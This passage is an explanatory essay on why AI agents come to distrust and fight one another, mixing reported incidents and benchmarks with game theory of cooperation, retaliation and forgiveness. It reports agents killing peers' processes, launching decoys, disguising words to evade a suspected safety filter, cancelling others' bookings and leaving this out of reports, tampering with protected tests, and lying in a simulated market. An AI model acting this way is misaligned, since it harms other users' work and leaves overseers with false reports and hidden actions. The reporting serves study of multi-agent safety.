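At least one similar fight began by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 agents assigned mathematics problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same working directory, where they shared files and a limit on how often they could call a service. Many killed the agents they shared these resources with and tried to avoid being killed themselves by launching decoys, giving their processes misleading names and running background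 scripts against duplicates.

Some of them also wrongly believed that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden words and shutting them down, so they began disguising the words they used. The real cause was other agents in the same directory, so the disguise could not have helped. Nobody had given these agents incompatible goals, and separate directories would have removed much of the conflict. Anthropic calls such turf wars very rare and had seen only this one instance in its monitoring of internal use.

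### How much of this was distrust?

The agents in the migration experiment really were in conflict, because one backend could not end up in three languages and each agent's success would undo the others' work. But they misjudged the motive, since nobody had told any of them to obstruct the others. Cutting off access makes sense against a saboteur, but against a peer with conflicting orders it protects one user's instruction at the expense of another's. In that case, it is more useful to ask the users what they want.

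The agents' belief that their peers were deliberately obstructing them also became true soon after it formed, once they started killing one another's processes. By then, an attack was poor evidence of a peer's original intent, because even a well-meaning agent might defend itself after losing its account. If an attacked peer has a 0.9 probability of retaliating whether or not it was originally hostile, its retaliation should not change an agent's estimate of how likely it is that the peer was hostile at the start.

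None of this establishes that distrust caused the sabotage, since an agent bent on finishing its task might remove whatever stands in the way without judging the other agents' motives. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access, which it described as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that harm against an endless war of installations that would make the system unusable. Because it still thought of the others as colleagues, it seems to have been more worried about the task than about an enemy.

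The best evidence on single-minded pursuit of a task comes from tests with no opponent. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in 268 situations where a new task needed something that an existing task was already using, such as a file lock, a graphics card or a meeting room. The existing tasks were mostly ordinary programs, so there was no other agent to suspect. In 44.5 per cent of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing one failed. One agent that had to book a room for a client meeting cancelled a team's regular meeting to free the only suitable room, then reported only that the booking was done.

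Failure to notice the conflict doesn't explain most of this interference. Xie and colleagues found deliberate interference in 68.5 per cent of the runs where the agent explicitly recognised the conflict, compared with 36.1 per cent of the others. Recognition may not have encouraged interference, since an agent can hardly target something it hasn't noticed, but it clearly didn't prevent it. The researchers also added an instruction saying that the environment was shared and asking the agent to avoid affecting existing work. Interference fell by only about 7 percentage points, to 49.9 per cent, even though telling an agent that others have a legitimate claim is close to supplying the missing explanation.

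These results also change the worked example. Across all the runs, agents with no ill will interfered deliberately 57.1 per cent of the time. If every non-hostile peer interferes at that rate, instead of the 10 per cent accident rate used earlier, one overwritten file raises the probability of hostility from 5 per cent to only about 8, and two raise it to about 12. Lost work is then weak evidence of malice because ordinary agents cause so much of it, but this applies only where tasks compete for something, as they always did in the benchmark.

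Xie and colleagues also found that in 31.9 per cent of the deliberate and successful takeovers they examined, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. If the lost work had belonged to another agent, that agent would have found a dead process and no explanation, which is how the suspicion in the worked example began.

Other accounts of the migration experiment also lean towards single-mindedness as the explanation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses it as a case of conflicting goals. Anderson fears that more aggressive training will make agents overeager, so that subtler mistakes set off conflicts. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* quotes a security researcher, Jeremiah Fowler, who suggests a simpler explanation than the paranoia in the headline. He says two agents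 that don't understand each other's intent or authority could cause a security incident simply because one comes to see the other as an obstacle.

Agents can misread evidence and pursue a task single-mindedly at the same time. When Anthropic investigated a series of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, it found that the models had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were operating on the real internet, and that they were willing to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". An agent set on finishing its task can use any explanation that lets it continue, and believing that other agents are saboteurs would work as well as believing that its environment isn't real.

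Both causes were probably at work in the migration experiment. Single-mindedness is enough to explain why the agents began overwriting one another's work. Distrust better explains why they described the others as obstructing them on purpose, and why many stopped fighting when they learned about the other instructions. But the fact that they stopped is ambiguous evidence, because an agent that had given up on an unwinnable fight might also stop and then describe its opponents generously. A cleaner test would be to tell half the groups about all three instructions at the start. If those groups fought just as hard, the lack of an explanation for the others' behavior would have had little to do with the fighting.

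### How people read intent

People make similar mistakes about one another. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders tend to see other governments' actions as more planned and coordinated than they are, and give too little weight to accident and confusion. They are also slow to see a rival's harmful act as a response to something they did themselves. Each migrating agent had overwritten other agents' work just by following its orders, so it had reason to think the others might be doing the same.

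Psychologists call the tendency to see hostile intent in ambiguous acts hostile attribution bias. In *Hostile attributional bias and aggressive behavior in global context*, Dodge and colleagues (2015) asked 1,299 children in nine countries to imagine incidents in which another child harmed them for unclear reasons. The same child was more likely to predict responding aggressively when the act seemed deliberate to them than when it seemed innocent. This held in all 12 cultural groups. The children only predicted what they would do, but comparing each child's answers across incidents makes it less likely that the result came from aggressive children giving hostile answers to everything.

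In Bayesian terms, a person with this bias has too high a prior for hostility, or treats ambiguous acts as stronger evidence of hostility than they are. This is a different problem from failing to think of an innocent explanation, and it needs a different remedy. Hearing about a possible cause, such as conflicting orders, may change the mind of someone who had never thought of it, but someone with a strong bias may consider it and still expect malice.

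Language models do not seem to have a general bias toward seeing hostile intent. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave models a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. When the doctor reported the fraud, the models rated an intention to harm others as a less likely motive than people did. The models included four recent ones from the Claude family, though not the versions in the migration experiment. Measurements inside one small open model, Gemma 4 12B, showed no sign of a suspicion of malice that its answers left out.

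Wu and Shi also asked Gemma to explain in its own words why an insurance employee had reported his colleagues or kept silent about them. People named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of their answers, depending on the version of the story. Gemma did so in at most 1 per cent. When the researchers added one sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, it was 7 per cent or less.

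So a model can start with a charitable view and drop it quickly when it has a reason. These answers don't show that Gemma overreacts, however, because a grudge is a good reason and a lost file is a much weaker one. Gemma was also judging people in a story, while the Claude agents were judging whoever had just undone their work. A model that is charitable as a bystander may be much less so when its own task is affected.

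Developers could try to make agents slower to suspect others, but agents that believe everyone are easy to exploit, as Anthropic's separate tests with a lying scout illustrate. Making agents tougher also has risks. According to Anderson, Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition after Anthropic had trained them to run businesses and to resist adversarial agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Because Anthropic added and removed both kinds of training together, it is unclear how much expecting adversaries contributed to the behaviour.

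Different models can also interpret the same cue differently. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three models software repairs that they could not complete without tampering with a protected test file, and varied the information they received about their peers' conduct and about who had authorised what. Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated such cues as a security matter. Claude Fable 5.1 paid most attention to where a message came from and what it covered. GPT-5.6 Sol largely ignored its peers' conduct but took apparent authority seriously. In a team that mixes these models, one agent could interpret a clumsy message as an attack while another interprets it as routine administration.

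## How doubt about a partner's doubt prevents joint action

The agents in the migration experiment had conflicting orders, but joint action can also fail when every agent wants it and none is hostile. In the stag hunt from the first section, each hunter gets 4 from a shared stag, 3 from a hare and 0 from hunting the stag alone. Hunting the stag therefore has the higher expected payoff only if a hunter is more than 75 per cent sure that its partner will hunt it too.

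In a larger group, the 75 per cent threshold applies to the chance that all the other members come. Suppose four robots must all lift a slab, with the same payoffs. If the other three decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be more than about 91 per cent likely to come for the fourth to join them, because the cube root of 0.75 is about 0.91. If each is only 90 per cent likely to come, the chance that all three come is about 73 per cent, and the fourth robot should search an outer room alone.

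A robot may also decide to stay away without doubting anyone's willingness. Suppose robot A knows that all four robots want to lift the slab, but believes that robot B puts each of the others' chances of coming at 90 per cent. B would then stay away, so A should stay away too. Even if A is wrong and B is already on its way to the slab, the lift fails because A doesn't come.

### Fear of the other side's fear

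In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether fears of this kind can grow through calculation alone. In the version published in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, he imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

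Schelling gave each side a payoff of 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack simultaneously. Each side also had some probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident, and both sides knew these probabilities. If the probability is 20 per cent, then, ignoring its own mistakes, a side can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 from holding back and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from attacking. Both sides should therefore hold back, and since each can see that the other should too, the risk of being attacked stays at 20 per cent. If the probability is above 50 per cent, both should attack, so fear of the other side's fear either adds nothing to the risk or makes an attack certain.

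Fear can grow gradually if it changes how often each side acts by mistake. Nervousness makes the man with the gun more likely to shoot by mistake, and Schelling showed that a warning system can make even a calm decision-maker more likely to attack by mistake. For example, two software agents might each run a monitor that locks the other out when it detects an attack. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. If one agent's monitor becomes more sensitive, the other agent has a reason to make its own more sensitive too.

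Suppose each monitor's false alarm rate is 2 per cent plus half the other's rate. Both rates then settle at 4 per cent. If each monitor instead adds nine tenths of the other's rate, they settle at 20 per cent. If each adds the whole of the other's rate, both rates keep rising until a lockout is certain, even if neither agent seeks conflict.

Trying to be safe can also frighten others directly. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the things a state does to make itself more secure make other states less secure. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Householders can usually avoid this problem, because bars on a window don't threaten the neighbours. Software agents can also protect themselves without threatening others, for example by keeping a private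 backup. Revoking everyone else's access, as some of the migrating agents did, is more like building a navy, because it makes the other agents less secure.

Talking about a suspicion can make it worse. A hunter may worry that a partner doesn't understand the plan, can't resist a passing rabbit, or doubts another member of the group. Jervis points out that if the hunter says so, the others become more likely to expect the hunter to defect, and so more likely to defect themselves. This gives the hunter more reason to defect.

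Jervis thought the harm from being let down mattered most. A hunter who will starve without food today may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his colleagues, and they are more likely to defect if they know he is starving. If being let down would do little harm, an agent can wait to see what its partner does instead of guessing. Jervis's example is a proposed guarantee that white Rhodesians who left the country would receive fair payment for their property. Many were willing to stay if most others stayed, but nobody wanted to be among the last to leave. The guarantee could have encouraged people to stay by reducing what they would lose if they left late. A reliable backup could similarly encourage agents that fear losing their work to keep cooperating.

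### How a small doubt spreads

Jervis believed that such spirals happen partly because the people in them don't understand them. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that a spiral can also trap players who understand it perfectly.

In one model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. Suppose the costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each pays its own cost. If only one builds, it gets 0.4 minus its cost, and the other loses 10.

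Governments with a cost below 0.4 will build whatever they expect the other to do. They make up only 5 per cent of the total. All the rest would prefer that nobody built, and in about 90 per cent of pairings both governments feel this way. But if a government thinks the other will build with probability *p*, it should build whenever its cost is below

0.4(1 − *p*) + 10*p*.

Every government knows that *p* is at least 5 per cent, which makes this limit 0.88. Governments with costs between 0.4 and 0.88 will therefore build out of caution, bringing the share of builders to 11 per cent. Every government can work this out, so *p* is at least 11 per cent, the limit rises to about 1.46, and the share of builders rises to 18 per cent. Repeating the calculation takes the share to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent. Both governments go through this reasoning before either acts, and both then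 build, even if both have high costs and would much rather not.

The spread depends on always having another government, slightly more nervous than average, that can be persuaded to build. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of governments whose cost of building is below *c*, and let *d* be the loss from being caught unarmed, which is 10 here. Baliga and Sjöström proved that every government builds, however small the gain from building alone, if *d* × *F*(*c*) is at least *c* at every possible cost. They call this the multiplier condition. It holds in the example because *F*(*c*) is *c*/8, and 10*c*/8 is never smaller than *c*.

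If few governments are nervous, the spread can stop early. Suppose 5 per cent still have costs below 0.4, but the rest have costs between 2 and 8. The limit rises to 0.88 as before, but no government's cost falls between 0.4 and 0.88, so no others decide to build. Peace is then possible but not guaranteed, because building is still the best response for a government that expects the other to build.

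Revealing one side's cost can also be enough to stop building from spreading, because the unravelling needs doubt on both sides. In the earlier example with evenly distributed costs, if everyone knows that the second government's cost is 3, the 5 per cent chance that the first is a committed builder is not enough to make the second build. The first government can see this, so it has no reason to build unless it is a committed builder. In this example, revealing one side's cost stops the spread whenever that cost is above 0.88.

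A third possibility is that some players will never attack. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2009), Baliga and Sjöström describe a more benign spiral that starts with these players. Suppose the costs are spread evenly from 0 to 20. Half of all governments now have costs above 10, so they would rather be caught unarmed than build. If committed builders make up 2 per cent, the same calculation as before shows that the share of governments that build stops rising at just under 4 per cent. This is the only possible outcome, because the certainty that many governments will never build reassures the next most peaceful ones, whose restraint then reassures others. If both sides might be committed builders but neither could be committed to peace, this reassurance never starts.

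Even a tiny uncertainty can be enough to prevent joint action when both players face the same conditions. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved this for games with two players and two choices. Suppose the value of a hare varies, and each hunter estimates it with a small error. When a hare is worth more than 4, each hunter should hunt hare whatever the other does. A hunter whose estimate is just below 4 knows its partner's estimate is about as likely to be above 4 as below. The partner is therefore at least 50 per cent likely to hunt hare. Hunting stag is then worth about 2 at most on average, so the hunter should take the hare, which is worth almost 4.

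Hunters with slightly lower estimates can reason in the same way about partners whose estimates are slightly higher. The same reasoning applies at each lower estimate until a hare is worth 2. Below that value, the stag is the better choice even if the partner is equally likely to hunt either animal. A similar argument starts from days when hunting hare does more harm than good, and it makes the stag the only sensible choice below 2. When a hare is worth 3, both hunters take the hare, although they know its value almost exactly and would prefer to share the stag.

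Baliga and Sjöström object that players in this argument know each other's payoffs almost perfectly, which is rarely true of governments. This assumption may be more realistic for two robots with similar sensors looking at the same slab. For larger groups, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that a single outcome still survives as the errors shrink, but which one survives can depend on the details of the errors.

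### The electronic mail game

Two agents may not be able to settle their doubts about each other by exchanging messages if messages sometimes go missing, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 with his electronic mail game. The game is about common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The following version uses the stag hunt's payoffs. On half of all days there is no stag, and an agent that hunts stag gets nothing. Only agent 1 can see whether there is a stag. If there is, agent 1's computer automatically sends a message to agent 2. Agent 2's computer automatically confirms the message, agent 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, which ends the exchange. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides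 what to hunt.

If agent 2 has received nothing, there is almost certainly no stag, so it hunts hare. If agent 1 has seen a stag and sent one message but received no confirmation, either the message was lost (probability 1 per cent) or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (probability 0.99 × 1 per cent). The first is slightly more likely, so there is a chance of just over 50 per cent that agent 2 has received nothing and is hunting hare. Agent 1 needs to be 75 per cent sure that agent 2 will hunt stag, so it hunts hare too.

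Next, suppose agent 2 has received that message, sent a confirmation and heard nothing more. Its confirmation is slightly more likely to have gone missing than agent 1's reply. If the confirmation went missing, agent 1 is in the position just described and is hunting hare, so agent 2 should hunt hare too. The same reasoning applies after ten messages or a thousand, because each agent must still consider whether its last message arrived and what the other will do if it didn't. A more reliable channel doesn't help. Even if only one message in a million goes missing, when an agent hears no reply, the chance that its own last message was the one lost is still slightly above one half.

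With a 1 per cent loss rate, the computers send 100 messages on average before one fails. By then both agents know that there is a stag, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels, but they never reach common knowledge. As in Carlsson and van Damme's result, the argument depends on whether the safe choice is better at roughly even odds. If a hare were worth only 1, an agent would need to be just 25 per cent sure of its partner, and the argument would fail at the first unanswered message.

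Few people would reason like this. Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that a player who saw 17 messages would still choose the safe option. People usually stop after a few steps of "he thinks that I think". If each player expects the other to stop, hunting the stag after 17 messages makes sense. Agents that stop early may therefore cooperate better than agents that follow the argument to the end.

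Even perfect reasoners can cooperate without common knowledge if the computers send one message and no confirmations. The confirmations prevented cooperation by giving each agent something new to be unsure about. Without them, agent 1 sees the stag and knows that its message has a 99 per cent chance of arriving. If agent 2 hunts stag whenever it gets the message, hunting stag is worth 3.96 to agent 1, which is better than 3. Agent 2 can then rely on agent 1 whenever the message arrives, so they catch the stag 99 per cent of the time when there is one.

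A mediator that tells both agents at once can also help. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that two players who receive their information symmetrically can choose the riskier but better option if messages fail rarely enough. With the stag hunt's payoffs and independent message failures, an agent that receives the mediator's message can hunt stag if the other agent's copy is more than 75 per cent likely to have arrived. But *Faulty Communication* found that Rubinstein's problem persists outside his unusual set-up, both when messages are timed more realistically and in groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all together.

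### Promises that cost nothing

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it has no direct effect on payoffs and doesn't bind the sender. Baliga and Sjöström found a way for cheap talk to stop the spread of doubt in the arms race model. The difficulty they had to overcome is that every government wants the other to stay unarmed, so all of them seem to have a reason to promise peace, which would make the promise worthless.

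Before deciding whether to build, each government calls itself a dove or a hawk. The nervous governments, whose costs are a little above those of the most aggressive group, say "hawk". Everyone else says "dove", including the most aggressive governments, which hope to catch the other side unarmed. Two hawks can safely refrain from building, because each has shown that it isn't one of the most aggressive. A hawk and a dove both build. Two doves refrain, unless one of them is one of the most aggressive governments. The nervous governments accept being called hawks because they care most about knowing what the other side will do. Their absence leaves a gap in the doves' costs, like the one between 0.4 and 2 in the earlier example, and the spread stops there.

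If committed builders are rare enough, cheap talk reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. But some players who claim to be doves will be lying. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one without intending to keep his word. Signals would be harder to abuse if faking them required a sacrifice. Cheap talk also can't fix a warning system that raises false alarms, and neither it nor trust helps in a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once.

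Language models respond strongly to non-binding messages in a stag hunt. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four models in a game where each got 10 points if all four hunted stag. Otherwise the stag hunters got nothing and the hare hunters got 3. An agent should therefore hunt stag if the chance that all three others will is above 30 per cent, which means about 67 per cent for each if they choose independently. In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0 per cent without messages to 96.7 per cent when each agent could first broadcast a single word. In groups made up of two pairs, with each pair from the same model family, it rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent.

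If an agent has no idea what the others will do and gives each even odds of hunting stag, the chance that all three will do so is only 12.5 per cent, so hunting hare is the better choice. The complete failure without messages therefore doesn't mean that the models were hostile or irrational.

Messages were less useful when agents could gain by letting others contribute. In another game, four agents each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Madmoun and Lahlou multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 of each token it contributed. Agents could also pay to punish one another by reducing earnings. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. An agent could have had 200 tokens by keeping everything if nobody had punished anyone. The researchers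 explain that agents became targets for exploitation and punishment when they signalled cooperation.

Madmoun and Lahlou also found that doubt can carry over from one game to another. They had some groups play short games first, including prisoner's dilemmas, and had Claude Opus 4.1 write lessons from them for the agents to read. In the shared-pot game without messages, these groups earned 153.6 tokens on average, compared with 211.7 for groups without this preparation. One agent cited the lessons as a reason to defect in the first round. When the researchers kept the games but replaced the lessons with bland advice, average earnings rose to 251.1 tokens. The warnings in the lessons, rather than the games themselves, seem to have made the agents pessimistic.

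### When some promises are false

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested how well the one-word messages help agents coordinate when some are lies. The researchers ran 720 trials of the same four-player stag hunt with models from six families. Each trial lasted five rounds, and the agents could see what happened in earlier rounds. In some trials, the researchers replaced one or two agents with simple programs that always announced "stag" but hunted hare. They called these agents Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for members of a system that behave arbitrarily.

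One such program was bound to prevent the group from catching a stag, since all four had to take part. The table therefore gives the percentage of the other agents that hunted stag in each round. Each row covers 20 trials with the original mix of four models.

| Lying agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| One | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 |
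| Two | 100 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 |

The agents' written reasoning shows that they noticed the betrayal after one round. But with one liar present, they still chose the stag well over a third of the time in later rounds. El Mir and colleagues describe this as a failure to adapt collectively. Once one member always hunts hare, the other three do best by hunting hare too, which earns each of them 3 points per round, but they averaged only 1.5. They trusted too much, given that the game offered no way to exclude the liar or hunt the stag without it.

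After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek usually hunted hare for the rest of the trial, while Qwen and Llama usually returned to hunting stag at least once. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned an average of 2.42 points per round, and Qwen and Llama earned 0.45. In one trial, Qwen wrote that cooperation had failed for four rounds but that the group's repeated cooperative words might be a sign of growing trust, and it hunted stag again.

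GPT-4o, tested in other mixes of models, sometimes made the opposite mistake. In 12 of 27 trials it hunted hare in the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. In one of these trials, all the players had announced "stag" in some form and GPT-4o had no evidence that anyone wanted to defect, but it took their different capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty.

When the program lied only half the time and hunted stag in the other rounds, the other agents' cooperation fell more slowly, from 97 per cent in the first round to 48 per cent in the last. The whole group caught the stag in 12 per cent of rounds. The program earned 2.64 points per round and the others 2.37, so everyone did worse than if they had all hunted hare throughout.

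### Knowing that some messages are hidden

El Mir and colleagues also ran trials without liars in which they restricted who could see whose messages. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' messages. In a star, one agent at the hub saw everyone's messages, and the others saw only the hub's. Only some groups knew about the restriction. The percentages are the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

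| Visible messages | Agents told | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Only the hub's, except for the hub (star) | 0% | 80% |

In the ring, agents that were missing messages without knowing it cooperated every time, so the missing information itself can't explain why cooperation collapsed among agents that knew they were missing the same messages. The researchers suggest that the agents who knew began to worry about the intentions of the players they couldn't hear. They may also have worried about each other's worries. Every agent in a ring can work out that its neighbours are each missing a message too, and that they may be too unsure to hunt stag.

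The prompts make it hard to know how much of the effect came from such reasoning. Agents in the informed groups also read an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompts left out the number of players and the past actions of players the agent couldn't see, so an agent in those groups might not have known that the unseen players existed. The wording seems to have mattered even when no messages were hidden, since cooperation was 70 per cent with one set of prompts and 100 per cent with the other. A better test would change only the sentence about who can see what. Most of the models were also old by late 2026, although the other mixes included Claude Sonnet 4.6.

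Keeping agents ignorant of a restriction would be a risky way to get them to cooperate. It worked here because all the hidden players were willing to hunt stag. An agent that doesn't know a fourth player exists can't protect itself if that player defects, and in a star it has no way to check what the hub tells it. When the researchers put one liar in a star whose members knew about the restriction, the other agents hunted stag 28 per cent of the time if the hub was honest and 13 per cent if the hub was the liar. Letting everyone see every message seems safer, because among the groups that knew what they could see, it was the only arrangement in which all four agents usually cooperated.

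## How one defection becomes lasting retaliation

In the stag hunt with a lying member, the agents that gave up on the stag after one betrayal earned the most, because the liar was never going to change. If the first defection had been an accident, the same reaction would have ended a partnership that everyone wanted. An agent often can't tell a deliberate defection from a mistake after one round, so it needs a strategy that works over many rounds that include both.

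### Tit-for-tat and a single mistake

The best-known rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and described them in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Tit-for-tat was among the simplest entries and won both. A player using it never defects first, answers each defection by defecting in the next round, and returns to cooperation as soon as its partner does.

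The trouble starts when an agent defects by mistake. Suppose the two competing agents that share a data service both use tit-for-tat. In the third round, a software fault makes A flood the service with requests. No other fault occurs in the ten rounds shown here, where C means cooperate and D means defect.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
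| **A** | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C |
| **B** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D |

In round 4, B retaliates for the flood. A saw B cooperate in round 3, so A is cooperating again when B retaliates. A retaliates in round 5, and they take turns from then on. Each agent alternates between 5 points and 0, averaging 2.5 per round instead of 3, and finishes the ten rounds with 26 points instead of 30. Both agents are following the rule perfectly, and the retaliation continues even if neither thinks badly of the other.

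Only another mistake can end the alternation. Suppose each action has a 1 per cent chance of coming out as its opposite. An error is equally likely to make the agent that was about to defect cooperate, which restores mutual cooperation, or to make the agent that was about to cooperate defect, which leads to mutual defection. Mutual defection lasts until another error restarts the alternation. Over a long game, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of four states: both cooperate, both defect, only A defects, or only B defects. Cooperation therefore falls to 50 per cent, and the mean payoff falls from 3 to (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25.

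Making errors rarer only delays the decline in cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. If *e* is the error rate, each player cooperates in round *t* with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)<sup>*t*</sup>. At an error rate of 1 per cent, this probability falls to 75 per cent by round 34 and 57 per cent by round 100. At 0.1 per cent, it takes about 350 rounds to fall to 75 per cent. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. The outcome is worse if errors can turn intended cooperation into defection but not the reverse, because two tit-for-tat players who reach mutual defection then stay there permanently.

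### Rules that forgive

The alternating retaliation stops as soon as one player responds to a defection by cooperating. A player using generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with some probability *g* after its partner defects. According to Molander, adding some generosity to tit-for-tat can fix the problem without exposing the player to exploitation.

The safe amount depends on the payoffs. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector. Here they are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains *T* − *R*, or 2. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − *g*, which costs it *R* − *S*, or 3. The defection doesn't pay if 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, so *g* can be at most one third. A partner that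 defects every time gets 1 + 4*g* on average, which is no better than 3 if *g* is at most one half. The highest safe value is whichever limit is lower:

*g* = min{ 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*) } = min{ 1/3, 1/2 } = 1/3

At this rate, a mistaken defection leads to two retaliations on average before one of the agents forgives. If the agents forgave half of all defections (*g* = 1/2), a partner could average 3.25 points per round by alternating between defecting and cooperating, more than it would get by always cooperating.

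"Safe" only means that the partner gains nothing by defecting. A partner that defects anyway, out of malice or because it is broken, does more damage to a generous player than to a strict tit-for-tat player. With *g* at one third, the generous player averages 0.67 a round against a constant defector, while the strict player averages close to 1.

The limit of one third also assumes that the game will last a very long time. If the chance of another round is δ, the limit becomes 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 26 per cent when δ is 0.9 and zero when δ is two thirds. Danger and scarcity shorten partnerships, so they lower the limit on forgiveness at a time when mistakes may be more common.

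When errors occur, generosity can also win out over strict reciprocity. The philosopher Patrick Grim describes a 1992 simulation by Nowak and Sigmund in which successful strategies spread through a population. Strategies close to constant defection spread first, then something close to tit-for-tat replaced them, and finally generous tit-for-tat took over. Strict retaliation seems to have been useful for clearing out the defectors but a poor rule to keep after they were gone.

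Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who is at fault instead of forgiving at random. A player that defects without provocation loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating. A player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner isn't. After A's mistaken flood in round 3, B retaliates in round 4, A doesn't retaliate in turn, and both cooperate in round 5. Each player loses one point because of the accident.

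Contrition works only if both players agree about what happened. The first section's stalled robot can be contrite, but the robot hidden by dust counts its move as cooperation. When its partner retaliates, the hidden robot treats this as an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn, so the two alternate defections as they would under tit-for-tat. A dishonest partner can also exploit contrition. If it can persuade a contrite agent that a file never arrived, it can defect for a round and present the defection as punishment.

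Under win-stay lose-shift, a player repeats its last action after getting a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after getting 1 or 0. When A defects by mistake, A gets 5 and keeps defecting, while B gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation without having to remember who defected first. But against a partner that always defects, a win-stay player cooperates every other round, so the defector averages 3 per round. That equals the reward for mutual cooperation, and if there is any chance that the game will end, defecting has a higher expected total payoff. A win-stay player can also start exploiting its partner by accident, because it keeps defecting if its mistaken defection goes unpunished.

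The next table compares the rules. The middle column assumes that both players use the same rule and each action has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong. The last column gives the long-run payoff per round that a partner that always defects earns against each rule when there are no errors.

| Rule | Cooperation with 1% errors | Payoff of a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 1 |
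| Generous tit-for-tat (*g* = 1/3) | 97% | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | about 98% | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 97% | 3 |

### How people deal with mistakes

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that people also cooperate less when noise disrupts play with a strictly reciprocating partner. They recommend generosity as the remedy. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied what people do when they aren't told to follow any rule. For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), they had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, there was a seven in eight chance of another with the same partner. In the main games, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's.

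A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. When the partner gained 3 points, no cooperative strategy could be an equilibrium, and people cooperated 32 per cent of the time. When the partner gained more, people cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones.

The players were slow to retaliate. In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they kept cooperating in 63 to 77 per cent of the rounds that followed a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in comparable games without errors. Once cooperation had broken down, they returned to it in 18 to 33 per cent of the next rounds, compared with 6 to 28 per cent without errors. Players in noisy games were therefore much more likely to tolerate a first defection, but only somewhat more willing to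 resume cooperating after they had begun to retaliate.

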